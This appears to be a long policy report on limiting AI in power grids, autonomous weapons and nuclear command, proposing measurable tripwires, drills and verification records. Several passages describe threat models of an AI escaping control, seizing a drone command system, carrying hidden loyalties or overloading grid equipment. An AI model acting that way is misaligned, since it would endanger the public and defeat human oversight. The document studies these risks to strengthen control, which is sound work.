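Most of the AI that grid operators describe gives advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine learning as decision support. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and decide what to maintain first. The American government is pushing further into live operations through its Genesis Mission, which funds tools to manage the grid and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

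California's grid operator has gone furthest among these examples. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro), an executive at the software supplier OATI describes AI agents that now help review planned outages across much of the western United States. Power stations and transmission companies submit more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Every night the agents analyse more than 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes and flag anomalies before the reviewers start work. Other agents answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages as conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. This is a supplier's account of its own product, so it is more reliable on what the system does than on how well it performs.

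Approval could also become a formality. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. If reviewers came to trust the AI and spent 20 seconds on each request, they would finish in about four hours and could catch only obvious mistakes. Khuhro's panel, asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. But reviewers who look only at what the AI has flagged won't find what it has missed. An inspector could measure how well reviewers catch dangerous requests by planting a few each month and counting how many they reject.

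None of these systems directly switches lines or dispatches power stations. The less visible risk may lie in customers' equipment. Utilities already use deep learning to coordinate small power sources and to adjust customers' consumption to suit the grid (demand response), according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. AI could control a large combined load of batteries, thermostats and car chargers even if the main control room used no AI.

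On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI systems, Utility Dive reports. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) says the companies will also have to report twice a year. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the commission cited the utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

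The order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A conventional dispatch program could fit this definition. In an inventory, such a broad definition adds only some paperwork, but a ban that used it would cover much of the existing grid. To turn the inventory into a tripwire, the commission would need to know which systems can act without approval and how much load they control.

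Checking the answers may be difficult. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without a record of this, an inspector cannot confirm that a person made a decision. CISA recommends giving each AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. This would at least show which account sent a command, though an employee could still copy the AI's suggestions without reading them.

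### Rules that already set limits

The US energy regulator certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006 to oversee the reliability of the high-voltage grid. NERC's standards require companies in North America to fill the real-time operating positions that matter for reliability with people who hold its certificate. Operators must pass an exam to earn the certificate and must keep up their training. This staffing requirement doesn't limit how much of the work software may do, so a utility could automate most decisions and still comply as long as certified operators filled those positions.

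Another NERC standard comes closer to a tripwire because it sets a measurable deadline and requires a drill. If a company loses its main control centre, its backup arrangements must be fully working within two hours. The company must test them every year, recording how long the switch takes and running on the backup for at least two hours. Regulators could extend the rule to cover the loss of an AI system.

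The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. These rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

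Even when the duties apply, they may not cover the most powerful systems. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. That clearly includes an AI that detects dangerous water pressure, but it might not include one that dispatches power stations, because the grid would need it to function. The Act also requires oversight, which is weaker than the Athens rule that a person must approve an action before it happens. An overseer may only be able to stop an action that has already begun. The red line in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* has the same weakness, because it only rules out operating critical infrastructure without human oversight.

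CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for that equipment. They also advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components and set performance thresholds at which control returns to older automation or to people. Each operator chooses its own thresholds, and all of the advice is voluntary.

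As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required anyone who put AI in control of critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It also required annual tests of their plan for running the facility without AI. The Montana Legislature's record shows that the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, then requested an amendment that replaced the shutdown requirement with a "risk management policy".

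The final law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is much weaker. Operators don't have to write the policy until after they deploy the AI, and a plan they prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law sets no deadline and doesn't require operators to run drills or show the policy to anyone. The Montana Legislature also limited it to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", without defining that term. The law exempts AI for "a narrow procedural task" and many chatbots that give recommendations.

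The law could make a stricter rule harder to adopt. It requires any state restriction on the private use of computers to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as such an interest. The final version lists only writing a risk management policy, although it leaves room for other interests. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still shows the law under a title about "requiring shutdowns", so a reader who saw only the title would think the law is much stricter than it is.

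### What Ukraine's engineers could do by hand

Manual fallback, the ability to run a system by hand when automatic control is lost, proved useful in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and destroyed the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again.

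The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. For months afterwards, staff had to operate some of the equipment manually. A year later, malware cut power to part of Kyiv by sending commands to breakers automatically, and engineers again restored power by hand, in little more than an hour.

The companies succeeded because they still had breakers they could operate by hand and people who knew how to use them. Grids that rely more on automation may have fewer of both. CISA warns that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Khuhro's panel reported that operators already face more complex conditions than their predecessors did, often with less experience.

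This ability can decline quickly. Suppose a company has 300 substations and 60 crews, and a crew needs 90 minutes to reach a substation and switch it by hand. Each crew has to visit five, so the job takes seven and a half hours. With half as many crews it takes 15 hours, and if only half of those crews have practised manual switching, it takes 30. The batteries that power a substation's relays and breakers during a blackout often last only about eight hours, so crews that arrive later might be unable to operate the equipment normally.

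Ukraine's success may not carry over to an AI that people have lost control of. The attackers did not keep interfering with the crews at the substations, and they left the large transformers intact. A hostile AI might overload transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or keep sending commands until someone cut its connections. The attacks also affected only parts of a grid, with power still available nearby. Restarting an entire grid without outside power is much harder.

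### Three quantities a regulator could track

The first is the amount of load under closed-loop AI control, meaning load that an AI can change without a person approving each action. Utilities could report it as a share of their total, but the absolute number of megawatts matters more to grid stability. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserves to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, which is only about 1% of its average demand. That gives regulators a danger level based on engineering, which they lack for robots. It is only an upper limit, because an AI could do more damage by switching a smaller load on and off repeatedly or by overloading one region.

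The count has to cover every company that uses the same AI. If ten utilities each let one supplier's model control 400 megawatts, each utility is far below the limit, but a fault in the model could move 4,000 megawatts at once. If the total doubled every year and the regulator needed two years to respond, the placement rule would put the line at 750 megawatts. If the regulator could withdraw permission within a month, it could set the line at about 2,800 megawatts.

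The second quantity is the time staff need to restore safe operation without the AI. For relays and frequency control, this means returning to conventional automation, since nobody can do those jobs by hand. For switching and dispatch, it may mean having people take over. NERC's two-hour limit for backup control centres is a reasonable starting point, although a task that goes wrong within minutes needs a shorter limit.

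The third is the date of the last drill. NERC's control centre standard and Montana's original bill both set a yearly interval. Inspectors should choose the day, because a company could otherwise wait for mild weather and call in extra staff. They should also have the crews operate real equipment, since merely switching the AI off and back on tests very little.

| Quantity | Example threshold | Response when crossed |
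|---|---|---|
| Load one AI can change without approval | 750 megawatts across all companies | No new connections until the regulator has reviewed the system |
| Time to restore safe operation without AI | Two hours | No new AI functions; more crews and training |
| Time since the last successful drill | 12 months | Supervised drill within 30 days |

Removing the AI from control immediately after a failed drill could cause the blackout the rule is meant to prevent, because the drill has shown that the staff cannot run the grid without it. The regulator would first have to freeze any expansion of the AI's role, then rebuild the crews and withdraw the AI's permissions step by step. This takes months and requires experienced operators to train new ones, so the threshold has to trigger while the company still employs people who can do the training.

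## Limits on weapons that select and attack targets

Armed forces, like grid operators, already leave the fastest jobs to machines. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to fire, so its crew sets the rules beforehand and can then do little more than switch it off. An enemy will also try to cut the radio link through which a person approves each strike, a problem that power stations don't have. Most proposed limits therefore specify which decisions a person has to make and at what point in an attack a machine may take over.

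### Where "autonomous" begins

An attack has six steps. Someone or something detects an object, identifies it (as a tank rather than a tractor, for example), selects it from the possible targets, approves the attack, strikes, and assesses the damage. In practice the steps overlap. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how NATO staff narrow a list of candidates in stages, checking the intelligence, the law and the commander's priorities. The crew must then identify the target again before firing. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff go through the same checks faster and in less detail.

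The table shows who takes each step with three kinds of weapon.

| Step | Missile fired at a chosen radar | Drone that flies the last stretch alone | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff | Pilot | Weapon |
| Identify | Staff | Pilot | Weapon |
| Select | Staff | Pilot | Weapon |
| Approve | Commander | Pilot | Nobody approves the individual target |
| Strike | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Assess | Staff | Staff | Staff |

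The Harpy is an Israeli munition that flies to a set area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and dives at the source of any match. People choose the area and the kind of target, and the weapon selects the individual radar. All three main definitions count the Harpy as autonomous and exclude the missile, and they differ mostly on borderline cases.

The US Defense Department's directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, which the older wording quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* makes explicit. Weapons that only attack targets a person has selected are "semi-autonomous". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes some fire-and-forget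 missiles in this class. The directive sets requirements for both classes but does not prohibit any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official explained in Breaking Defense (2023). The main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

These terms are from the January 2023 version of the directive. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon not to use the revision to shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

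The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition as the directive. In 2015 it specified that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it.

The third definition comes from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 agreed to it in September 2026. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without intervention by a human operator, identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life. A draft from June explicitly excluded systems whose users determine the specific target or group of targets.

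EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) criticises the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment a weapon can work without, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery. Under the looser wording, a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to an attack. In a network where the sensors and computers in use change from hour to hour, nobody could say in advance which ones make up the weapon.

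States also disagree about what "select" means. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the United States and more than twenty other countries use against missiles and aircraft. It finds, tracks and fires at targets without help from an operator, so the directive's definition covers it. But Britain argued in 2018 that such a gun only detects objects that match settings a person has entered, and doesn't select them by its own reasoning. By that standard, almost no existing weapon would be autonomous.

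Choosing only the kind of target in advance also leaves a legal question open. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC suggests that an operator must complete that check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible for a weapon like the Harpy, because the duty applies to the specific object attacked, and nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon finds it. If Sari is right, the weapon carries out part of the verification that the law requires.

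None of the three definitions covers software that only proposes targets. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts, and a person decides whether to attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person is involved. This would close a large gap by covering such software, but it leaves out the Harpy, which the researchers consider predictable enough for older rules.

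### What the Geneva conference decided

The September text was meant to prepare for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. The number of countries that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Jurist reports that during the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

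The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement that the majority supports. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the account reflects that position, but its description of the outcome matches other reports.

Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. Early on Saturday, supporters of a treaty dropped the word "protocol" and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its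 head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Under its mandate, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft provisions, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. It must "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, so a single member could prevent its adoption, and the instrument need not prohibit anything. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. The Swiss government called it a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

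The consensus rule matters more than the word "elaborate", because Russia could still have blocked the finished treaty in 2028 even if it had accepted "negotiate". Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. That could produce a strict treaty, but the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

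### The arguments for and against a binding treaty

Supporters say that governments wrote the laws of war for people who make decisions, and that those laws don't settle who is accountable when a machine picks the wrong target. The ICRC makes the most specific proposal. In ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for two rules that the experts' draft lacked:

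- Nobody may develop or use autonomous weapons that target people directly.
- Other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. The second rule deals with targets whose status can change. A bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object.

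The experts' draft would have forbidden lethal autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required realistic testing, traceability, and human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final version as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but one that understates how far the talks had come.

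The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and it binds states and individuals whatever machines they use. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. American delegates have also argued for years that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) supports part of this case, arguing that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits where and how armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban.

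Russia adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

Israel made a similar legal argument in earlier CCW meetings. Its delegates said that people exercise judgement when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so the law doesn't require a separate decision at the moment of each strike. They also argued that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers in some situations. Israel also has practical reasons for its position, since it makes and exports the Harpy and depends on defences that must intercept rockets within seconds.

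The war in Ukraine has added a strong military argument against such limits. A pilot steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera over a radio link, and jammers near the target break that link in the last few hundred metres. Armies can replace the radio link with a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam, or let the pilot mark a target on the screen and have the drone's computer track its image the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army that gave up autonomous navigation would need roughly four to seven times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

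A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked isn't autonomous under any of the three definitions, so a treaty could leave this technique unrestricted. But with different software, the same camera and computer could search for a target if jamming broke the link before the pilot had marked one. As jamming improves, the link fails farther from the target, which makes adding that software more tempting.

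The two sides are closer on some weapons than their statements suggest. The ICRC's rules would allow the Phalanx to shoot down missiles and a jammed drone to select and attack a tank without an operator. They would forbid the same drone to attack infantry this way, which would be a real military disadvantage in a war where armies use drones to hunt individual soldiers. The argument that existing law suffices is weak against limits of this kind, because it is easier to agree on whether a weapon's target list includes people than on whether an attacker took enough precautions. Russia's and America's objections are stronger against a requirement as vague as "meaningful human control".

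### Why outsiders can't see who chose the target

An inspector cannot tell from a drone's parts whether a pilot marks every target or the drone finds its own. The camera, radio, computer and warhead are the same in both cases, and an army can switch from one to the other by changing the software, perhaps minutes before take-off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a munition may also shift between the two modes depending on its mission. Limits on these weapons are therefore harder to verify by inspection than limits on nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh.

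Battlefield evidence rarely shows whether a weapon selected its own target. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions with a true "fire, forget and find" capability against retreating troops in 2020. The incident became the most cited candidate for a first autonomous attack on people. Sari thinks the report doesn't establish how much of the target selection the munitions performed. Wreckage shows which weapon hit a target, and sometimes what that weapon was able to do, but not whether a person or the weapon selected the target.

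Even a genuine approval may involve little review. In 2024, +972 Magazine interviewed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check every target independently. An outsider with a complete list of approvals couldn't have resolved that dispute, because the list would show an approver's name beside every strike whichever account was true.

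### Records that an inspector could check

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who support a ban, proposed a partial way to verify compliance. Each state would keep a tamper-evident record of every engagement, showing what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. The record could stay secret because the state would deposit only the record's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data, with an international body. If the state later altered the record, even by a single frame of video, it would no longer match the deposited code.

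If a drone hits a convoy on 3 May and witnesses say that no one was in control, the international body asks for the record of that strike, computes its hash and compares it with the hash deposited in May. A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the deposit. If each hash also incorporated the previous one, the state couldn't delete the record of a strike without breaking the chain.

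A match doesn't prove that the record was true to begin with. A dishonest army could have software press the approval button and record the result perfectly. The system also can't reveal a strike that the army never logged, unless evidence such as wreckage or a witness's video points to it. And the records show how well a state's sensors work, so a government at war would be reluctant to hand over even one.

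Later proposals call for checks inside the weapon itself. In *AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt of Georgetown University considered both inspections and continuous monitoring as ways to check compliance with limits on military AI. One technique, remote attestation, is already common in commercial computing. A secure chip signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded. An inspector could compare a drone's signed statement with the software version that the parties had approved, and a match would prove that the drone was running that version at that moment. However, the drone might load different software later, and the inspector would also need to know that no second computer was hidden on board.

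A limit on hardware would be easier to check. A drone with no computer capable of recognising a vehicle can't choose one to attack after losing its link to its operator, so the absence of such a computer would be strong evidence of compliance. But suitable processors are small, cheap and useful for navigation, so few armies would agree to leave them out.

Together, these methods could establish that particular weapons had approved software and that particular records were unaltered. This could help an honest government show that it had kept a promise, but it couldn't give much assurance about a government that wanted to cheat, because that government could keep some of its drones out of the scheme.

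### Measuring whether approval is real

An army, or the parliament that oversees it, can learn more than a foreign inspector because it can read the logs. Three indicators would be useful: how many targets each operator approves per hour, how long each approval takes, and what share of strikes a weapon completes after losing its communications link.

The first of these could rise quickly. Emelia Probasco, also at Georgetown, reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. In exercises, its targeting team of about 20 people had roughly matched the output of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

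Suppose a drone brigade has ten operators who each spend 20 hours a week approving targets that software proposes. To test them, inspectors mix in 50 false targets, such as an ambulance labelled as an armoured vehicle. If an operator approves a false target, the software blocks the attack.

| | A week in January | A week in June |
|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Approved per operator per hour | 6 | 60 |
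| Typical time per approval | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| False targets rejected | 46 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Strikes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Completed after the link was lost | 100 (10%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Target chosen by the drone after the link was lost | 0 | 500 (5%) |

In both weeks the brigade could truthfully report that its operators had approved thousands of targets, but by June they were letting most of the false ones through, so their approval no longer gave much protection. Of the 4,000 strikes completed after the link was lost, 3,500 hit targets that operators had already marked. The brigade should report the other 500 separately, since only those were autonomous under the main definitions.

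The army might turn these indicators into a tripwire by agreeing to limit the software to ten proposed targets per operator per hour whenever operators reject fewer than 80% of the false targets. The limit would stay in place until the operators pass a new test. It takes effect within a day and keeps the brigade in action. The army might also agree that if a drone chooses the target itself in even one strike, it will ground that version of the software until investigators find the cause.

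Operators could easily inflate their approval times by waiting before they press the button. The false-target tests are harder to cheat, provided that operators can't recognise the false targets. Fifty tests a week are too few for a narrow threshold, because a team that really catches 80% could score from about 70% to 90% by chance. The larger weakness is that a brigade under attack will want to return to 60 targets an hour, and its own commander may be the officer who can suspend the limit. Someone outside the brigade would therefore need to hold that authority.

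### When a supplier sets the limit

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its Pentagon contract, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to Hiebert, the company objected to autonomous weapons at least until its models could ensure that they wouldn't fire on civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake.

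The Pentagon held that elected governments and the law decide how an army fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. That concern deserves serious consideration, because an unelected supplier that can withdraw its software during a war has power over the outcome.

On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and gave itself six months to remove the company's models. OpenAI agreed to take over the work the same day. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces relied on Anthropic's models for operations in Iran hours after the designation. Legal experts quoted at the time expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail.

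As a tripwire, the contract had an indicator (use of the model in a fully autonomous weapon), a threshold (the first such use) and a response (the company could object or end the contract). Reporting was weak because a supplier may not be able to see what a customer does on a classified network. Anthropic kept its own models out of the uses it objected to, but the contract's main weakness was that the Pentagon could seek the same capability from another supplier. The punishment of Anthropic also gave other companies a reason not to set similar limits.

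OpenAI's agreement relies on running its models only in the cloud. The company's national security chief argued that this keeps them out of weapons, because an autonomous weapon needs a model on board. This technical limit is easier to check than a promise about use, and it rules out a drone that runs the model after losing its link. But it doesn't prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to connected weapons.

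NSPM-11 then made supplier limits harder to enforce. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that forbid suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. A supplier can still decline to sign a contract with these terms.

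A law would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. The provision would face the same problem of definition as the Geneva text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can yet agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

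### How much force could act without people's cooperation

A rule that a person must approve every strike does not set a minimum number of approvers. Twenty loyal officers could approve a thousand strikes an hour against their own capital and still comply. The Geneva talks are about protecting civilians and soldiers in war, which is a separate problem from preventing a small group, or an AI that no one controls, from using an automated army to take power. A limit that addresses one problem may do nothing about the other. For example, limits on autonomous weapons could cover the Phalanx gun on a warship, which would be useless for a coup.

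Armies have so far needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained President Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. A force of machines would remove that obstacle if the machines obeyed whoever controlled them.

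*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. The report also warns that the risk can arise before most of an army is automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out of the way.

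Its remedies mainly concern how AI systems behave and who can use them. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would share access to advanced capabilities. These measures are sensible, but all are hard to verify, and a hidden loyalty may be the hardest thing to find in a neural network. A limit on the automated share of a country's force would be a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on knowing what a model would do.

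Such a limit needs two indicators: the share of a country's usable force that could act without human cooperation, and the smallest number of people who must cooperate to use a given part of that force. Suppose two armies each want to use 1,000 armed drones at once. In one, every drone needs a pilot and two people to load and launch it, so 3,000 people have to cooperate. In the other, 20 operators direct all the drones and 200 technicians prepare them, so 220 people are enough. If robots replace the technicians, the number falls to 20. If an AI then seized the command system, the number would be zero. An inspector who checked only whether people approved the strikes would see no difference between the first three cases.

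The dangerous level is uncertain here too, but past coups offer some guidance, since they have needed only a small part of an army. Suppose a government sets the dangerous level at an automated share of 4% of the force, under the command of fewer than 500 people. If that share doubles every year and the government needs two years to respond, the placement rule puts the line at 1%. The government could respond by dividing the drones among separate commands with separate keys, without giving up any weapons. The share should reflect where the forces are and what they can do, since a hundred armed drones at a barracks in the capital may matter more than a thousand on a distant border.

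The United States is building an organisation to which such a count could apply. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because military purchasing couldn't keep up with the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A single command would make the automated force easier to count. It could also reduce the number of people needed to direct that force, depending on whether the services keep their own keys and can refuse an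 order from the centre.

The army would have to report both figures in secret, because an enemy could use them to find its weak points, and a parliamentary committee could have auditors test them. The auditors would ask each group of officers, technicians and contractors to stand aside in an exercise and see whether the drones still flew. The test could miss a backdoor that lets one person bypass the others. It also depends on the government wanting to know the result, and a leader planning to rule by force would have the most reason to cancel the exercise. Parliament would therefore have to write the test into law while the automated share was still small, and give the auditors the right to report a cancelled exercise as a failed one.

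## Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

The red line with the widest support is that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments agree on it easily because few see any advantage in letting a machine start a nuclear war. RAND doubted that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction, but a nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Although a parliament can send auditors to its own drone brigades, no nuclear-armed state lets foreigners inspect the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

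A prohibition also suits this danger better than a tripwire. Once a computer had the authority to launch, it might use it within minutes, so the rule has to hold from the start. Other states can hardly tell whether a country is following the rule. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would have made the final decision. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, and experts still disagree about how much of it was automatic.

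### From warning to launch

A launch decision comes near the end of a chain with five links:

1. Early warning: satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles.
2. Assessment: officers judge whether the signals show an attack, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Options: staff present the leader with possible responses, most of which planners drafted years earlier.
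4. Decision: the leader chooses a response, or chooses to wait.
5. Launch: officers check that the order is genuine and send it to the crews, who fire the missiles.

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15. Suppose warning and assessment take five minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes another five. A president who wants to launch before the missiles land then has 20 minutes to decide in the first case and five in the second.

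Governments define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The American definition includes situational awareness and planning. In China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems. A promise about command and control might therefore cover early warning in one country but not in the other.

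### What each pledge covers

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision itself, one of the five links. It does not mention the warnings and options that reach the leader beforehand, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, in a paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could mean that the promise also covers early warning, but the three governments did not list the actions they consider critical.

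According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), the United States put that wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before the launch in November because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed that non-binding text, including Pakistan and the three original signatories. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have joined none of these pledges.

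American law concentrates on the last step, carrying out the president's decision. The 2025 defence authorisation act made it national policy, though not a legal prohibition, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that orders are genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* still listed reporting requirements and further defence authorisation language among the steps Congress could take.

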